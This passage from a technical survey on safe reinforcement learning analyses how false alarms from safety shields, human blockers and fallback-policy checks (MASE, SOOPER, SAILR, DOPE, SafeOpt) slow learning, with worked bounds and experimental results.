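Wachi and colleagues also show when false alarms stop affecting the best policy. Suppose that policy always keeps a safety margin of at least *ζ*, so *g* ≤ *b* − *ζ*. The prediction *μ* is at most *g* + *Γ*, and therefore

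*μ* + *Γ* ≤ *g* + 2*Γ* ≤ *b* − *ζ* + 2*Γ*.

Once *Γ* has fallen to *ζ*/2, the right-hand side is at most *b*, and MASE permits every action the best policy takes. If *c* is also large enough for the penalty to outweigh any possible reward, the best policy with penalties is the same as the best safe policy without them.

For an episode of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.1, the formula requires *c* to be about 8.7. The agent then loses 174 points for stopping at an uncertainty of 0.05. At an uncertainty of 0.5, which is more typical of early training, it loses 17.4 points, which is still more than it can earn in 17 steps.

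Because many early penalties are unnecessary, MASE also revises them in its stored data whenever it updates its uncertainty estimate. Its reward rule removes a penalty if the state now has a permitted action and increases it if the state still has none.

In two simulated navigation tasks, MASE stayed within the cost budget in every episode. Its final policy earned less reward than the other methods' policies, but those methods broke the budget. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimate was sometimes too conservative, causing emergency stops that kept the agent from exploring.

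### Letting a person block the action

A person can recognise dangers that no written rule covers. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Each block replaced the action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about four hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over.

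The Blocker stops every action whose danger score exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it only as far as the agent needs to learn the game. With this approach, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders played well and caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

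The main burden is the person's time. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples. That makes 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, so collecting 120 catastrophic examples at that stage would take about 110 days.

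This change also affects the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a blocker catches every catastrophic action and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. If one action in 166 is catastrophic, about nine in ten alarms are false. If the rate falls to one in 100,000, there are about 5,000 false alarms for every correct one. As the agent becomes safer, nearly all its remaining blocks and penalties are mistakes, unless someone adjusts the threshold.

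*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to dangers that the agent has to avoid several steps in advance, such as a sliding puck that brakes slowly. Before each action, the program simulates up to ten steps under the agent's current policy, and an ensemble of four blockers checks these steps for catastrophes. If the predicted probability of a catastrophe is too high, a planner replaces the action.

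Whether the program raises an alarm therefore depends on what the agent would do next. It raises one if the puck still has room to stop but the current policy would not brake. The action itself is safe because the agent could still brake in time, so the alarm counts as false. Blocking the action still makes sense until the agent has learned to brake.

Here the person only labels which states are dangerous, whereas the person watching the Atari games supplied the safe action as well. An agent can also ask a person about an action before taking it and learn from the answer.

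### Recording the proposed or the executed action

When a filter changes an action, the designer has to decide whether the agent should learn about the action it proposed or the one that replaced it. The rover's agent proposed 8 metres, but the rover drove 7.5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares two approaches. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns the value of the proposed 8 metres, as if that command had produced the result. The other treats the filter as part of the policy, so learning accounts for the correction to 7.5 metres.

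Treating the filter as part of the environment is simple, because the learning algorithm does not have to account for it. But proposals of 8, 9 and 20 metres all lead to the same drive of 7.5 metres, so the agent does not learn to prefer one to another, even though 8 metres is safe and 20 would take the rover over the cliff. The records also go out of date, because once the filter has enough data to permit 8 metres, the old entries for that command still describe a drive of 7.5 metres.

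Storing the executed action avoids this problem, because driving 7.5 metres has the same result whatever the filter permits. Gronauer and colleagues store this action and whether the search succeeded. But such records contain nothing about the blocked action, so they cannot show that it was safe. They also suit only algorithms that can learn from actions the agent did not choose.

A designer could avoid the question by training without a filter and adding one afterwards, at least in a simulator where accidents do no harm. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that this often reduces performance, because the controller has not learned to work with the filter. In their tests with simulated and real drones, including the filter in training improved performance. But the controller then also adapts to the filter's false alarms and may keep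 avoiding actions that a better filter would allow.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter does not reduce final performance if the filter is permissive enough. In its experiments, agents trained with a filter did as well as unconstrained agents, and sometimes better. A filter that keeps blocking safe actions the best policy needs is not permissive enough.

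### How a penalty teaches the agent to avoid a safe action

Suppose a car can drive through a gap between two tyres and earn 10 points, or drive around them and earn 5. Both routes are safe, but the shield repeatedly blocks the gap and sends the car around. If the agent records the executed action, its estimate for the gap does not change. If it records the proposed action, its estimate for the gap approaches 5, the same as for the detour. If each alarm also carries a penalty of 8, the estimate approaches −3, and the agent learns to avoid the gap.

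The effect can outlast the false alarm. Suppose the shield now permits the gap, and the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. After *n* passes through the gap, the estimate is 10 − 13 × 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 5 after ten passes. If the agent tries the gap only at random, in one episode out of a hundred, ten passes take about 1,000 episodes. Without the penalty, one pass would be enough.

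Xu and colleagues use a penalty that can have this effect even without an alarm. In the puck task, the penalty equals the predicted probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by 100 once that probability reaches 92%. The agent loses 0.91 points in a state with a prediction of 91%, but 93 points in one with a prediction of 93%, almost as much as the 100 points it gets for reaching the target. It therefore has a strong reason to avoid a state with a high prediction even if the state is actually safe. Lowering the 92% bound enlarged the area with high penalties and slowed learning. Beyond a certain point, lowering it further did not prevent any more catastrophes.

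Removing the penalty completely did not work well either. The agent's results varied widely, and it did not find the best policy, because the blocker kept it from experiencing most of the dangers it had to learn about. A penalty changes what the agent will try next, which is useful after a correct alarm but harmful after a false one.

Penalties also make false alarms harder to discover than missed ones. In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An early version of Saunders and colleagues' Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way in a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The agent found this missed alarm by pursuing reward, and the rising death rate exposed it. When a false alarm brings a penalty, however, the agent learns to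 avoid whatever triggered it, so the only sign of the error is reward that the agent never earns.

### An experiment with false interventions

Some methods learn from interventions alone, without any other reward. One of them, RLIF, gives the agent a negative reward whenever an intervention begins (*UniIntervene++*, 2026). *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* compares RLIF with a new method, RIFT, which also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. In one experiment, the agent has to land a simulated spacecraft, and a simulated supervisor stops the episode when the agent makes a serious mistake. The experiment then adds random false stops.

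If a false stop occurs with probability *p* at each step, the probability of at least one in an episode of *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

At a rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one alarm in 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%. The table below gives the success rates without interventions after training. The per-step rates assume that a successful landing takes 500 steps.

| Episodes with a false stop | False stops per step | Success with RIFT | Success with RLIF |
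|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99% | 66% |
| 40% | 0.10% | 97% | 58% |
| 80% | 0.32% | 92% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.46% | 91% | 67% |
| 95% | 0.60% | 85% | 38% |
| 99% | 0.92% | 61% | 59% |

RIFT lost only two percentage points when false stops affected 40% of episodes, and eight when they affected 90%. Most of the loss came at still higher rates, and at 99% RIFT had no clear advantage over RLIF. The margins of error for RLIF, between 14 and 24 points, are too wide to show a trend.

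False stops do harm mainly because they end the episode early, so the agent never sees the rest of it. At the highest false-stop rate in the table, the agent gets halfway through a landing without a false stop in only 10% of attempts, and to the end in 1%, so it has the least data about the touchdown, which decides whether the landing succeeds. Missed interventions had a much smaller effect on RIFT. Even when the supervisor failed to react to 99% of the steps where it should have stopped the agent, RIFT succeeded 95% of the time, because the agent saw the rest of the episode and only received the penalty less often. These figures measure what the agent learned and don't count crashes during training.

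Random false stops are also easier for the agent to cope with than false alarms from model uncertainty. They are equally likely after any acceptable action, so they do not teach the agent to avoid any particular one, whereas an uncertain model repeatedly raises false alarms about the same unfamiliar actions.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to that situation. The supervisor stopped the spacecraft for descending at speeds an expert pilot uses in successful landings. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The agent could therefore complete the task despite repeated false alarms when another safe way existed and it had an incentive to find it.

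How the agent records a stop affects what it learns, even if there is no penalty. Suppose it expects to earn 50 more points from its current state. If it records a false stop as the natural end of the task, it values that state at zero, which has the same effect as a penalty of 50. When the experimenters recorded stops this way and set the penalty to zero, the agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate fell sharply. They solved the problem by treating the stop as an interruption, so the agent still counts the reward it expected to earn afterwards.

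## How much do false alarms slow learning?

The damage from false alarms over a training run depends on how often they occur and how quickly they become rarer as the model improves. Wendl and colleagues analyse this for SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), the algorithm they used to train their race car. They separate the reward lost through needless use of the fallback policy from the other losses of learning, and prove that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But with realistic numbers, their formula gives no useful estimate of how long false alarms last, and they did not count false alarms in their experiments.

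### When SOOPER switches to the fallback policy

Before each action, SOOPER estimates what the whole episode would cost if the agent took the action and then followed the fallback policy. The agent may act only if

*C* + *γ*ᵗ · *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *d*.

Here *C* is the cost so far, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, *γ*ᵗ is the weight given to costs from step *t* onwards, and *d* is the safety budget. If the sum reaches the budget, the fallback policy takes over.

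Suppose the budget is 25 and the car has already incurred a cost of 10. The model predicts a further cost of 6, and SOOPER adds 5 for model uncertainty. Without discounting, the total is 21, which is within the budget, so the car may go ahead. If SOOPER adds 12 instead, the total is 28, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy takes over. If the predicted cost of 6 is correct, the car would have incurred a total cost of only 16, so the alarm is false.

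The check tests whether the agent could still hand over control to the fallback policy one step later, not whether the agent's own plan is safe. The car can therefore enter places that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as the fallback policy could get it out again at an acceptable cost.

Once the fallback policy takes over, it keeps control for the rest of the episode. The printed algorithm seems to repeat the test at every step, but the safety proof relies on the switch being permanent. Each false alarm therefore slows learning a lot, especially if it comes early in an episode.

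If the last action passed the test, the cost so far plus the fallback policy's expected future cost is below the budget, even under the worst model in the confidence set, so switching now keeps the expected total within the budget. If the agent never switches, every action has passed the test, so the expected total also stays within the budget. This guarantee holds for all episodes simultaneously with probability 1 − *δ*, however bad the agent's own policy is.

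It does depend on the fallback policy, which must meet the budget under every model that was plausible before learning began. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, the fallback incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would. This is a strong assumption, because a policy that learned to drive around the tyres must keep cost just as low as the best safe policy would, even when it takes over at high speed between two of them.

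### What the agent learns from a switch

SOOPER trains its policy in a simulation based on the learned model. A simulated run ends wherever the check would switch to the fallback policy, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from that point. If the fallback policy would earn 30 more points, but only 24 under the worst plausible model, the agent receives 24. It therefore benefits from avoiding the switch only if it can safely earn more than 24 points another way.

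*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced an earlier algorithm, SAILR, that also ends training runs at an intervention. SAILR intervenes when the proposed action looks sufficiently more dangerous than the fallback policy's action. Like SOOPER, it turns the constrained task into an unconstrained one that a standard learning algorithm can solve. But SAILR's designer has to choose the reward that the agent receives at an intervention, and a large penalty after a false alarm can teach the agent to avoid a safe action. SOOPER instead uses an estimate that stays close to the reward the agent would actually lose by switching to the fallback policy, if the model is accurate.

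SAILR's guarantee compares the final policy with any other policy. According to Wendl and colleagues, it ensures good final performance only if interventions die out over time, and the SAILR paper gives no formal conditions under which they do. SOOPER's analysis is meant to fill this gap by showing that needless switches become rarer as model uncertainty shrinks.

### Separating the fallback loss from the planning loss

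To isolate the effect of false alarms, Wendl and colleagues imagine that the agent has the best safe policy from the start but must still run it under SOOPER's check. The policy is safe without the check, so any reward it loses comes from needless switches. This lost reward is the *fallback loss*.

The agent has to find a policy by planning with an imperfect model, so that policy may earn less reward than the best possible one. The *planning loss* is this difference in reward, measured in a task that follows the true environment but ends whenever a switch occurs.

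Suppose the best safe policy earns 100 points per episode without the check and 80 with it, so the fallback loss is 20. In the task that ends at every switch, the best policy earns 85 points and the agent's current policy earns 70, so the planning loss is 15. The regret for this episode is at most 20 + 15 = 35. It can be smaller because the fallback policy earns only its worst-case reward in this task. If the agent actually earns 72 points, the regret is 28.

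### How likely is a needless switch?

Let *m* be the smallest amount of budget left at any point if the best policy acts and the fallback policy then takes over, calculated with the true costs. A needless switch happens only if SOOPER overestimates the cost by at least *m*.

The size of the overestimate depends on the model uncertainty *U*, added up along the path that begins with the best policy's action and continues with the fallback policy. Later steps count slightly less. Wendl and colleagues show that the overestimate is at most *νU*, where *ν* is a constant. They then apply Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. If the average overestimate is 1 and the margin is 5, for example, the overestimate can reach 5 at most 20% of the time. In general,

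chance of a needless switch ≤ *ν* · E(*U*) / *m*,

where E(*U*) is the expected uncertainty. Halving the uncertainty halves the bound, and so does doubling the margin.

The constant *ν* equals *λ*(2 + *λ*), where *λ* is the amount SOOPER adds to the cost for each unit of uncertainty. If the model were right about the path and its cost, SOOPER would overestimate the cost by *λU*. The model may also predict too high a cost, which can add as much as another *λU*. SOOPER also sums the uncertainty along its predicted path instead of the path the car would take. These two sums can differ by as much as *λU*, and SOOPER multiplies the difference by *λ*, which can add another *λ*²*U*. The total overestimate is therefore at most 2*λU* + *λ*²*U*, which equals *νU*.

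### From rarer switches to a limit on total regret

The bound so far depends on the uncertainty along a path that the check may prevent the agent from taking. If the fallback policy always does something else, the agent cannot collect data on that path. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume that the fallback policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, so it occasionally takes the action that the best policy would have taken. This lets them replace the uncertainty along the blocked path with the uncertainty along paths the agent does take, but it multiplies the bound by another constant.

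That constant can be enormous. The race car has two commands, steering and throttle, each between −1 and 1. If the fallback policy's commands have a standard deviation of 0.5, the constant is at least 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it exceeds 10⁴². If the fallback policy never varies its actions, this step of the proof fails.

SOOPER also gives the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions while it plans. The bonus steers the agent towards data that improve the model and enlarge the certified safe set. Many earlier methods enlarge the set in a separate phase that ignores the task's reward, so they can perform arbitrarily badly until that phase ends. With the bonus, Wendl and colleagues can limit the regret of every episode.

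Adding up the episodes gives a total regret after *N* episodes that grows at most in proportion to

*Γ*^(7/2) · √*N*,

where *Γ* is the information gain from the theory of Gaussian processes. If *Γ* stayed the same, the bound on average regret per episode would be ten times lower after 10,000 episodes than after 100. In fact *Γ* grows with the data. The total grows more slowly than the number of episodes only if *Γ* grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of *N*. This holds for the squared exponential kernel, but not for every kernel.

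### Putting numbers into the bound

The safety proof requires

*λ* = *c* · *γ*/(1 − *γ*) · (1 + √*k*) · *β*/*τ*.

Here *c* is the cost scale, *k* is the number of state dimensions, *β* is the multiplier that sets the width of the confidence set, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the noise. Take a cost scale of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, four state dimensions, *β* = 2 and noise of 0.1. Then

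*λ* = 99 × 3 × 2 / 0.1 = 5,940,

and *ν* = 5,940 × 5,942, or about 35 million.

If the margin is 5, the bound on the chance of a needless switch is below 100% only when the accumulated uncertainty is below 5 / 35,295,480, or about 0.00000014. Above that level, the bound does not rule out a needless switch at every step. Even with a margin of 100, the largest total cost possible in this example, the uncertainty would have to be below about 0.0000028.

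False alarms may be less common than the bound suggests, because the proof adds up the worst case at every stage, and the worst cases need not occur together. SOOPER's check is also less demanding than the bound, because it multiplies the uncertainty by *λ* rather than *ν*. If the model's cost prediction is correct, an action passes as soon as *λU* is smaller than the margin. The table compares the two thresholds.

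| Example | *λ* | *ν* | The check allows the action if *U* is below | The bound is informative if *U* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5,940 | 35 million | 0.00084 | 0.00000014 |
| Noise of 1 instead of 0.1 | 594 | 354,000 | 0.0084 | 0.000014 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 540 | 293,000 | 0.0093 | 0.000017 |
| Margin of 0.5 instead of 5 | 5,940 | 35 million | 0.000084 | 0.000000014 |

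Suppose the car repeats the same action in the same state for the whole path and can take 60 readings there per second. After *n* readings, the uncertainty in each state dimension is about 0.1/√*n*. In the first example, the check would clear the action after about 560 million readings, or 109 days, and the bound would become informative after about ten million years.

Even 109 days is far too long for a robot, so the theoretical *λ* makes the check itself extremely prone to false alarms. This is partly because the formula doesn't account for the largest possible cost. If the uncertainty is 0.01 at every step, SOOPER adds 5,940 to the predicted cost, although an episode in this example can cost at most 100.

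The theorem is still useful because it shows that needless switches fade under its assumptions, though it doesn't show that they fade within a robot's lifetime.

### When the best policy uses most of the budget

The bound on the chance of a needless switch is inversely proportional to the margin *m*. The bound on total regret also contains 1/*m*², so halving a small margin can make the regret bound four times as large. At a margin of zero, the regret bound is infinite.

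Wendl and colleagues rule out that case by assuming that the best safe policy stays strictly below the budget, though it may come arbitrarily close. In many tasks, however, the best policy uses the whole budget. We can still apply the theorem by comparing the agent with a slightly more cautious policy, such as the best one that costs at most 20 when the budget is 25. The bound would then leave out any extra reward the agent could have earned by using the last 5 units of the budget.

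Another problem is that the argument that *m* is positive uses the best policy's average cost, while *m* is defined as the smallest value over all possible histories. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 60 in the tenth. Its average cost is 6, well within a budget of 25. In the high-cost episode, SOOPER switches to the fallback policy when the cost so far plus the estimated future cost reaches 25. More data would not prevent this, because the check applies to a single run, like the shield in Heck and colleagues' example. The regret theorem therefore requires the best policy to keep a margin on practically every run, which is stricter than meeting the budget on average.

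### Earlier bounds depend on a different gap

Two 2021 papers, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* by Liu and colleagues and *DOPE* by Bura and colleagues, had already proved regret bounds for agents that must stay safe throughout learning. Both papers deal with finite environments, where the agent can keep a table of counts, and assume a known baseline policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Their regret bounds grow in inverse proportion to the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget. Liu and colleagues show that the designer needs only an upper limit on the baseline's cost that is below the budget, not the exact cost.

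In each episode, *DOPE* looks for the policy with the best optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost stays within the budget. At first, the allowance for uncertainty can be so large that no policy qualifies. The agent then follows the baseline for a fixed number of episodes. During this phase, false alarms rule out every safe improvement on the baseline.

A narrower gap prolongs this phase because the allowance must shrink to fit inside the gap. The allowance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so reducing the gap from 5 to 1 makes the phase about 25 times as long.

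The gap still matters afterwards because it affects how often the agent must follow the baseline to offset a policy's excess pessimistic cost, as in the proof for the robust shield. If the policy's pessimistic cost is 2 over the budget, the agent must follow the baseline 29% of the time when the baseline's pessimistic cost is 5 under the budget, and 67% of the time when it is 1 under. Once more data reduce the excess to 0.2, these figures fall to 4% and 17%.

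For both of these algorithms, the designer can widen the gap by choosing a more cautious baseline, if one exists. SOOPER's bound uses the best policy's margin, which the designer can widen only by changing the task or the budget. If the best policy uses the whole budget, only the earlier bounds still apply.

Part of this difference arises because SOOPER's proof analyzes the best policy itself running under SOOPER's check, whereas the earlier proofs can use a mixture of that policy and the baseline, with enough of the baseline to pass. In practice, SOOPER can also learn a policy slightly more cautious than the best one, and it handles continuous states and camera images, for which a table of counts is impractical.

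### Results in simulation

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replace the Gaussian process in their theory with an ensemble of neural networks and use the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. They also treat *λ* as a setting to adjust, and do not report the values they used. A value near 5,940 would almost certainly have left the fallback policy in control throughout training. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version they tested, as with the hand-picked multipliers in SafeOpt.

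SOOPER was compared with other methods on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with a two-legged robot, walking with a humanoid, steering a robot around vases and hazard zones, and driving a race car past obstacles. In each task, the fallback policy was trained in a simulator whose physics differed from the target environment's, and learning then continued in the target environment. In the pole task, for example, the pole's length and the motor's strength were different. For the race car, the first simulator ignored how the tyres interact with the ground.

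The other methods were SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method. The last two are common ways of training under a cost constraint, and neither guarantees safety during learning. All three methods started from the same policy as SOOPER. Wendl and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and estimated rewards and costs from batches of 128 runs.

SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks throughout training. On each task, its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. Wendl and colleagues also combined SOOPER's safety check with CRPO. This combination stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER and reached a lower reward. Both use the same rule for switching, so how much learning suffers also depends on whether the agent learns from the switches and explores to improve its model.

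In a separate test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in the navigation task, which makes the goal harder to find. SOOPER's fallback policy had learned to reach the larger goal, while SAILR's braked. Both methods met the constraint, but SOOPER learned faster. Switching to a policy that still heads for the goal slows learning less than switching to one that stops the robot. In the same test, two versions that had to learn a policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes.

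However, an overly cautious fallback policy need not lower the final reward. In a harder navigation task, Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER with three fallback policies that differed in caution and initial reward. It stayed safe and reached near-optimal performance with all three.

SOOPER also worked with a fallback policy that had learned from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator. In another version of the pole task, the agent's only input was three consecutive 64 × 64-pixel greyscale images. It came close to the best possible reward, and Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was the only method compared that stayed within the budget throughout.

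### Results on the race car

On the real race car, delays in the controls and the motion-capture system made the task harder. Over five seeds, the car eventually earned about twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout.

This result puts a loose limit on the damage from false alarms. If an alarm had sounded at the start of every episode, the car would have earned only the fallback policy's reward. Doubling the reward means the agent often kept control long enough to take a better route. But nobody knows the highest reward a safe policy could earn on this track, so the result doesn't show how much reward the car still lost to false alarms at the end. It also doesn't show how much sooner the car would have improved without them.

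### Did anyone count the false alarms?

None of the experiments measures false alarms directly. The closest evidence is from a test on the pole task and the simulated race car, in which Wendl and colleagues found that the fallback policy took over less often as training progressed. When they removed the early endings from the simulated training runs, the agent could not learn that it was triggering the fallback policy, and its costs remained high.

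The theory predicts that the number of switches will fall, but a fall could have two causes. The model may have become more accurate, so the check stopped rejecting safe actions. Or the agent may have learned to avoid whatever triggers the check, dangerous or not, and still be losing reward.

Another test on the pole task varied *λ*. Higher values kept the agent within the budget more consistently but earned less reward. Wendl and colleagues describe the loss as small. Some of it probably comes from false alarms, since a higher *λ* makes the check reject more actions even though the environment is the same. But the loss also includes reward that the agent could have earned only by exceeding the budget.

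An experimenter could count false alarms directly in the simulated tasks. At each switch, they could save the state and the rejected action, then take that action in the true simulator and follow the fallback policy to the end of the episode. Repeating this many times would give the true average remaining cost. If that plus the cost so far is less than the budget, the alarm was false. Letting the agent continue with its own policy from the same saved state, with the check computed from the true dynamics, would also show how much reward the agent lost because of the false alarm.

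## Why can a false alarm persist, and how do algorithms clear it?

A false alarm can last as long as the agent runs, because the shield stops the agent from trying the rejected action and finding out that it is safe. An experimenter can test the action in a simulator, but an agent learning in the real world needs other evidence to clear the false alarm, usually from similar actions that the shield already permits.

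### Why accidents correct the model and false alarms do not

Suppose an agent tries each action 20 times, and from then on uses only actions that have failed in at most 2% of their trials. An action with a true risk of 1% is safe by this standard, but it has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 trials, which would put its observed failure rate at 5% or more. If it does fail, the agent stops using it, so its record never improves.

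The second action is dangerous, with a true risk of 5%. It has a 36% chance of getting through the 20 trials without a failure, in which case the agent keeps using it. With continued use, the observed failure rate eventually rises above 2% and the agent stops. The accidents that follow a missed alarm therefore correct the model, but a false alarm produces no data to correct it because the agent avoids the action.

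A pessimistic shield can raise the first false alarm even without unlucky data. In the earlier example with a 1% limit, an action that never fails needed 368 trials to pass. If the shield is active from the start, the agent can't run any of those trials.

### Best actions that the agent never tries

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated 20 × 20 grid where an agent has to cross a narrow bridge without entering unsafe squares. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. Each action works as intended 96% of the time, and each of the other four outcomes has a 1% chance. The agent can see unsafe squares up to two steps away but does not know how often its actions will fail.

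The agent starts with a *prior*, which describes its beliefs before it has any data. A prior works like a set of imaginary trials. The uninformative prior contains one trial for each of the five outcomes, so the agent gives each a probability of 20%. The weak prior contains 12 trials for the intended outcome and one for each of the four slips, so the expected chance of a particular slip is 1/16, or 6.25%. The strong prior contains 96 trials for the intended outcome and one for each slip, which gives 1%, the true value.

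For each action, the agent calculates the expected risk *ρ* of entering an unsafe square within two steps, and the variance *V* of that estimate. The action passes if

*ρ* + √(*V* · *C*/(1 − *C*)) ≤ the permitted risk.

*C* is the confidence the agent requires, and it falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

Lowering *C* reduces the allowance for uncertainty but leaves the expected risk unchanged. Suppose one neighbouring square is unsafe and the agent has only the uninformative prior. Looking one step ahead, the expected risk is 20%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The left-hand side is 53% at *C* = 80%, 36% at *C* = 50%, and approaches 20% as *C* approaches zero. The action passes a limit of 33% once *C* is low enough, but however low *C* is, it can't pass a limit of 1% until the agent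 has tried it 95 times without slipping into the unsafe square.

The table shows averages over ten agents and includes a second version of the task with diagonal moves. Episodes that ended without a crossing or a failure ran out of time.

| Prior | Permitted risk | Crossed, 5 actions | Failed, 5 actions | Crossed, 9 actions | Failed, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 81% | 11% | 60% | 35% |
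| Uninformative | 1% | 34% | 28% | 23% | 35% |
| Weak | 33% | 85% | 6.4% | 89% | 7.8% |
| Weak | 1% | 77% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Strong | 1% | 81% | 2.9% | 78% | 3.1% |
| Strong | 0.33% | 84% | 0.2% | 86% | 0.4% |
| No safety check | – | 28% | 66% | 25% | 75% |

With five actions, the uninformative prior and a 1% limit, the agents crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in their first 500 episodes. When Mitta and colleagues extended the run to 1,500 episodes, more than half of the agents still did not find a near-optimal route. Agents with the strong prior found one under the same limit, so lack of knowledge, rather than the limit itself, mostly held the others back.

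Mitta and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is specific to the uninformative prior. When the agent first comes near an unsafe square, all actions look equally risky and none passes the safety check, so it picks one at random. If it picks "stay" and doesn't move, that one real trial lowers the expected risk of staying from 1/5 to 1/6. Staying now looks safest, so the agent repeats it, and each repetition makes it look safer. The agent leaves only when it slips, after 25 steps on average, and it stays again on its next visit. In one run, the agent visited one square far more than any other for this reason.

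The other cause can affect any prior. If the initial belief puts the best actions above the limit, the agent never tries them and the belief never changes. This may have happened with the weak prior in the nine-action version, where the agents crossed in 3.5% of episodes under the 1% limit and in 89% under the 33% limit.

Mitta and colleagues regard this second effect as the algorithm working as intended, since any agent with a safety guarantee has to leave some places unexplored. This defence is fair when the true risk is too high. With five actions, for example, walking along the edge of an unsafe area carries a true risk of about 2% over two steps, so a 1% limit should block it. But with nine actions and the same limit, agents with the strong prior crossed in 78% of episodes, so most of the weak prior's losses in that setting came from false alarms.

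More alarms did not always mean fewer accidents. With the uninformative prior and five actions, the stricter limit raised the failure rate from 11% to 28%. When every action triggers an alarm, the agent can no longer use the alarm to choose between them, and an agent that stays near a hazard has more chances to slip into it.

However, some lasting false alarms do little harm. With five actions and a 1% limit, agents with the weak prior estimated the risk of slipping at six times its true value, yet they crossed almost as often as agents with the strong prior and failed far less often. They took another good route, one square further from the hazard.

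### How SafeOpt learns from neighbouring actions

SafeOpt can learn about a blocked setting by trying safe ones nearby. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives SafeOpt a rule for choosing which certified setting to try next.

SafeOpt makes two lists of certified settings. The *maximisers* are those that could still be the best. The *expanders* are those where a good reading could certify a new setting. SafeOpt then tries the setting on either list that has the widest confidence interval.

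The test for an expander is optimistic. If *u* is the upper end of the confidence interval at *x*, then *x* is an expander when some uncertified setting *x*′ satisfies

*u*(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

where *L* is the limit on the slope, *d* the distance and *h* the safety threshold. Suppose *L* is 2 and the score at *x* lies between 0.1 and 0.9 above the threshold. The lower end certifies settings up to 0.05 away. The upper end would certify settings up to 0.45 away, so if a setting 0.2 away is still uncertified, *x* is worth trying. If further readings narrow the interval to between 0.1 and 0.3, even the best case reaches only 0.15, and *x* is no longer an expander for that setting. Optimism here costs at most a wasted trial, because the pessimistic test has already certified *x* itself.

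The rule also ensures progress. Sui and colleagues prove that once SafeOpt knows the score at every expander to within *ε*, either the next reading enlarges the certified safe set or the set already contains everything an agent could certify with that precision.

On 100 random functions, with 100 different starting points each, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable score within 100 trials than Safe-UCB, which uses the same safety test but always tries the certified setting with the highest possible score. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it did not try low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set. The trial that would clear a false alarm may earn little reward, so an agent that only seeks reward can miss it. The difference was smaller on recordings of how rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation, where both methods safely explored a large part of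 the reachable settings.

### Seeking uncertainty inside the safe set

SafeOpt has to keep a list of settings, which is impractical when each setting is a neural network with thousands of weights. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned model of the environment instead. In its first stage, the algorithm ignores the task's reward. Among the policies whose worst-case cost stays within the budget, it picks the one whose path passes through the most model uncertainty. The data from each episode reduce the worst-case cost of policies already in the safe set, which allows new policies to join it. After a fixed number of episodes, a second stage looks for the policy with the most reward. SOOPER's exploration bonus serves a similar purpose to the first stage without needing a separate one.

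In the theoretical version, a new policy *π* joins the safe set if some policy *π*′ already in it satisfies

*P*(*π*′) + *D*(*π*, *π*′) ≤ *d*.

Here *P* is the worst-case cost under the confidence set, *D* is the most that switching from *π*′ to *π* could add to the cost, and *d* is the safety budget.

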